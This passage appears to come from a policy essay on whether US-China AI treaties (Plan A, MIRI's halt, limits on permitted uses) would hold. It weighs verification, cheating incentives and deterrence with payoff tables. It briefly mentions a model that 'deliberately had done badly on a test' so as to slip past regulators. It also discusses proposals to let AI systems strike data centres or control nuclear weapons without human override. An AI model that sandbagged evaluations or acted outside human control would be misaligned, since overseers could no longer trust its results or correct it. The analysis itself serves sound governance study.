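| Can the lagging state still respond? | Yes, but at great cost to itself | Yes, with help from other members | Only by means it already has, such as nuclear weapons |
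| Would it find a breach in time? | Probably if the chips are hidden, but doubtful in declared data centres by the late 2030s | Probably for large training runs, but doubtful for research | Probably not |
| What would the leader lose? | Most of its chips and new factories, if China carries out its threat | The coalition's cooperation, and perhaps its own safety | Little, unless the forbidden use also endangers the leader |
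| When does compliance look weakest? | In the last years before 2040 | When one government thinks it can build superintelligence safely | When the forbidden use first works, or in a crisis |

### Plan A in the late 2030s

Hidden chips are probably not the plan's weakest point. Alexander reports the project's estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A rough calculation supports the second estimate. If quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a secret effort with 1.5 per cent of the usual number of chips would run at about 12 per cent of the usual speed and take about eight years to do one year's work. Copying published methods would speed it up, which is one reason the plan gets most of its progress from additional chips instead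 of better methods.

The additional chips make a breach inside the declared data centres more dangerous. Forethought estimates that the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A cheat could also start using every published method that the two governments had judged too dangerous.

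The pause in Gan's main example lasted 18.9 months, while Plan A's has to last five years. With that example's payoffs, inspectors would have to find a breach within about five weeks on average in 2033, and within a day and a half in 2040. The other side would also have to respond immediately.

Forethought's most serious doubt is whether China would respond at all if the United States broke the deal. China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. Each country would be left with a reserve of chips in storage, which the plan divides in the old proportions of 80 to 8.

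For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that survival is worth 1 to a state and full strategic control is worth 4, as in Gan's example. Suppose also that a state's share of control depends on its share of the two countries' chips.

| China's response to an American breach | China's share of the two countries' chips | Payoff if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race with the data centres intact | 36% | 2.45 |
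| Destroy the data centres and race with the reserves | 9% | 1.36 |

If the slower race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the destruction lowers China's payoff by another 0.2, carrying out the threat is worth 0.89 to China. China would do it only if it believed the faster race carried a risk of catastrophe above 64 per cent. The United States has much less reason to hesitate after a Chinese breach, because destroying the data centres would raise its share from 64 to 91 per cent. The United States would carry out the threat whenever it considered the faster race at least as dangerous as the slower one.

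The threat therefore deters the lagging state much better than it deters the leader. Dividing the reserves in the 2040 proportions of 35 to 20 would lower China's threshold from 64 to 28 per cent. But the United States would then be unable to regain its old lead if the deal collapsed, so it might refuse to sign.

The economic damage could also be far greater than 0.2. To prevent a cheat from rebuilding quickly, its rival would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a breach. That would make the threat more credible but conflict with the November 2026 understanding on human involvement.

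Its other suggestion is to limit chips and let methods improve slowly, so that less unused power builds up. The two governments could add chips later if this approach failed, but would find it hard to destroy chips and factories they had already built. However, systems improved through better methods may be harder to understand and control. In an online discussion of the plan, a member of the AI Futures Project defended the reliance on chips, provided that each side could destroy the other's.

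The gap could also reopen outside AI. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The plan would confine the fastest growth to special zones that both sides monitor, but monitoring would not by itself equalise the growth rates.

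The two governments would also have to agree each time they raised the ceiling on capability. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Without them, a leading state that wanted a higher ceiling could force a renegotiation. An agreed formula for raising the ceiling would give the lagging state some protection.

*AI 2040* sets a restart date about a decade after signing, partly because its authors expect a longer agreement to fall apart. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports their estimate of about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 6 per cent a year. A lagging state might accept that risk, but it is unlikely to be spread evenly. New American presidential terms begin in January 2033 and January 2037, and a breach becomes more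 tempting as computing power accumulates.

### The halt when someone thinks building is safe

The halt treaty depends on both governments continuing to fear superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) holds that if anyone builds it with present methods, the most likely outcome is a catastrophe. A leader that believes this has little reason to cheat, even if no other state could punish it.

Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a large training run. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so leaving such small groups unmonitored is a modest risk. A shipping container with 100 of them would need nine or ten months, and an outside observer could easily miss it. But Google trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations in 2022, so a nation that cheated by slightly exceeding the limit would still be a long way from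 superintelligence.

The limit protects less as training methods improve. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training every year, then after a little over six years a training run at the limit could match one that now needs a thousand times as many operations. If the ban on research held the improvement to 30 per cent a year, the same gain would take about 26 years. A long halt therefore needs the research ban, although inspectors would find it harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they accept that advances in AI or in development methods could weaken it.

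Domestic regulators could also fail to enforce an agreement. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how Chinese laboratories and local officials might persuade regulators to overlook first an underreported training run and then a model that had deliberately done badly on a test, until a laboratory was working towards superintelligence. Nvidia's lobbying over export controls suggests that the United States has a similar weakness.

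The halt would be hardest to maintain once one government privately concluded that it had learned to build superintelligence safely. As in the earlier example, it would then prefer building to keeping the treaty. It could plausibly argue that the condition for ending the halt had been met, while its rival might see no evidence that the danger had fallen. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring both governments to approve the evidence and limiting how quickly either could restart.

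The AI Futures Project considered recommending a full shutdown but decided against it, because getting governments to agree would be hard and the agreement would be unstable. If the agreement broke down after 20 years, the race would resume. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced systems again might then take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another agreement.

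A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more once the rest had been destroyed. The critic answered that most chips probably wear out after about five years, and that a state would have trouble hiding new factories or an army of robots. Destroying the supply chain is the strongest foreclosure guarantee in any of these proposals, since neither state could restart quickly. It would also cost the leader more, because American companies and their suppliers in allied countries dominate the industry.

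### Permitted uses when the forbidden use first works

One advantage of agreeing on permitted uses before deployment is that no company or military command depends on the forbidden use yet. The two governments may also be unsure which of them that use would benefit. But the agreement does not slow the growth of the gap between the two nations, and a compliance test on the day of signing can be very misleading.

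Suppose the two states agree never to use AI to hunt each other's missile submarines. When they sign, neither would gain anything by breaking the agreement, because no system can find the submarines. Once the leader has a system that can, it would gain a great deal by using it and have less to fear from retaliation, because the submarines it could destroy are the ones that would retaliate.

The agreement on nuclear decisions is safer, because a leader that let a machine launch its weapons would put itself in danger too. It would be weakest in a crisis. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, and a government that expected its rival's machines to react in seconds might remove its own officers from the decision.

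The other side would probably not discover a violation in time, because it could consist of new software and orders inside some of a state's most secret systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying, which is why this kind of agreement is easiest to reach on uses that neither side wants. It can reduce the chance of an accident, but a lagging state should not rely on it for protection from a leader with a decisive strategic advantage.

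### The dispute over seeking a treaty

Some critics oppose these treaties because they doubt that superintelligence is coming soon or would be that powerful. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the writer Timothy B. Lee, who finds the plan so implausible that he is not sure where to start. Lee sees little common ground between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, do not. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee about the technology but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose the plan.

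Others accept the danger but think that a decisive strategic advantage would void any earlier promise. Friedman argues that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an agreement, but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is a fair objection to any treaty that offers only inspections, but Plan A also has penalties, and it ends by removing certain decisions from both governments' control. If AI systems that neither government could override controlled the nuclear weapons, the lagging nation would no longer have to rely on the leading nation's promise not to use them first.

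That ending has its own commitment problem. Each government would have to believe that the AI systems were loyal to neither side, and whichever was due to hand over its weapons second could refuse once the other had done so. Handing them over in smaller, matched batches would help, but the second government could still keep its last batch.

Supporters of a halt think shared danger can replace much of the enforcement that other agreements need. Abecassis and his colleagues at MIRI compare their coalition to defensive alliances that former rivals formed against an urgent common threat. Such alliances show that enemies can cooperate without trusting each other. But countries allied against a third country don't control the enemy they face, whereas any member of an AI coalition could create the threat itself and might hope to profit from it.

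One participant discussing *AI 2040* thought that governments frightened enough to adopt either plan would probably not want a secret project. Nate Soares of MIRI is less confident about Plan A. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people working with AI systems on safety would probably reach wrong answers and carry on anyway. He still thinks attempting Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

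Mutual vulnerability is another reason for optimism. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will keep working as AI advances, the lagging state would probably survive a broken treaty, though it could still lose its share of the benefits.

Many opponents expect China to cheat. The plan puts the chance that a secret Chinese project would succeed at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China might sign and cheat whatever the odds. But China would also get the American slowdown by complying, so the slowdown gives it a reason to sign but not to cheat. If China were caught, the slowdown would probably end. The objection is stronger if American restraint would last for some time after a breach, because China would then risk less by cheating.

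Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the United States' lead to gain time and bargaining leverage. Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal broke down, and that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator. It still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase this danger.

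A larger lead gives the United States more to offer and more time to make its systems safe, but it also makes American promises harder to believe, as Stafford and Trager's example showed. If the United States intends to trade its lead for a treaty, it therefore has to do so while China can still seriously punish a breach.

China's willingness to sign is just as uncertain. According to Alexander, *AI 2040* treats it as plausible because China is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. A participant in the discussion of the paper objected that a treaty could make Chinese citizens richer while weakening the leaders who have to approve it. The reply was that those leaders might lose power, or even their lives, if the United States won, though they seem to regard AI as merely an important economic and military technology. The danger gives them a low fallback value only if they recognize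 it. Leaders who think second place is tolerable will demand better terms or refuse to sign.

Friedman reports that the authors put the chance of governments adopting the whole plan at between 3 and 15 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and a contributor to the plan, thinks it would hold up fairly well if governments adopted only part of it, and he sees verification and transparency as its core. The two governments could start work on these before they agree on a pause. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centres to take one or two years to develop, so a government that waited for a crisis before starting would have to negotiate without it.
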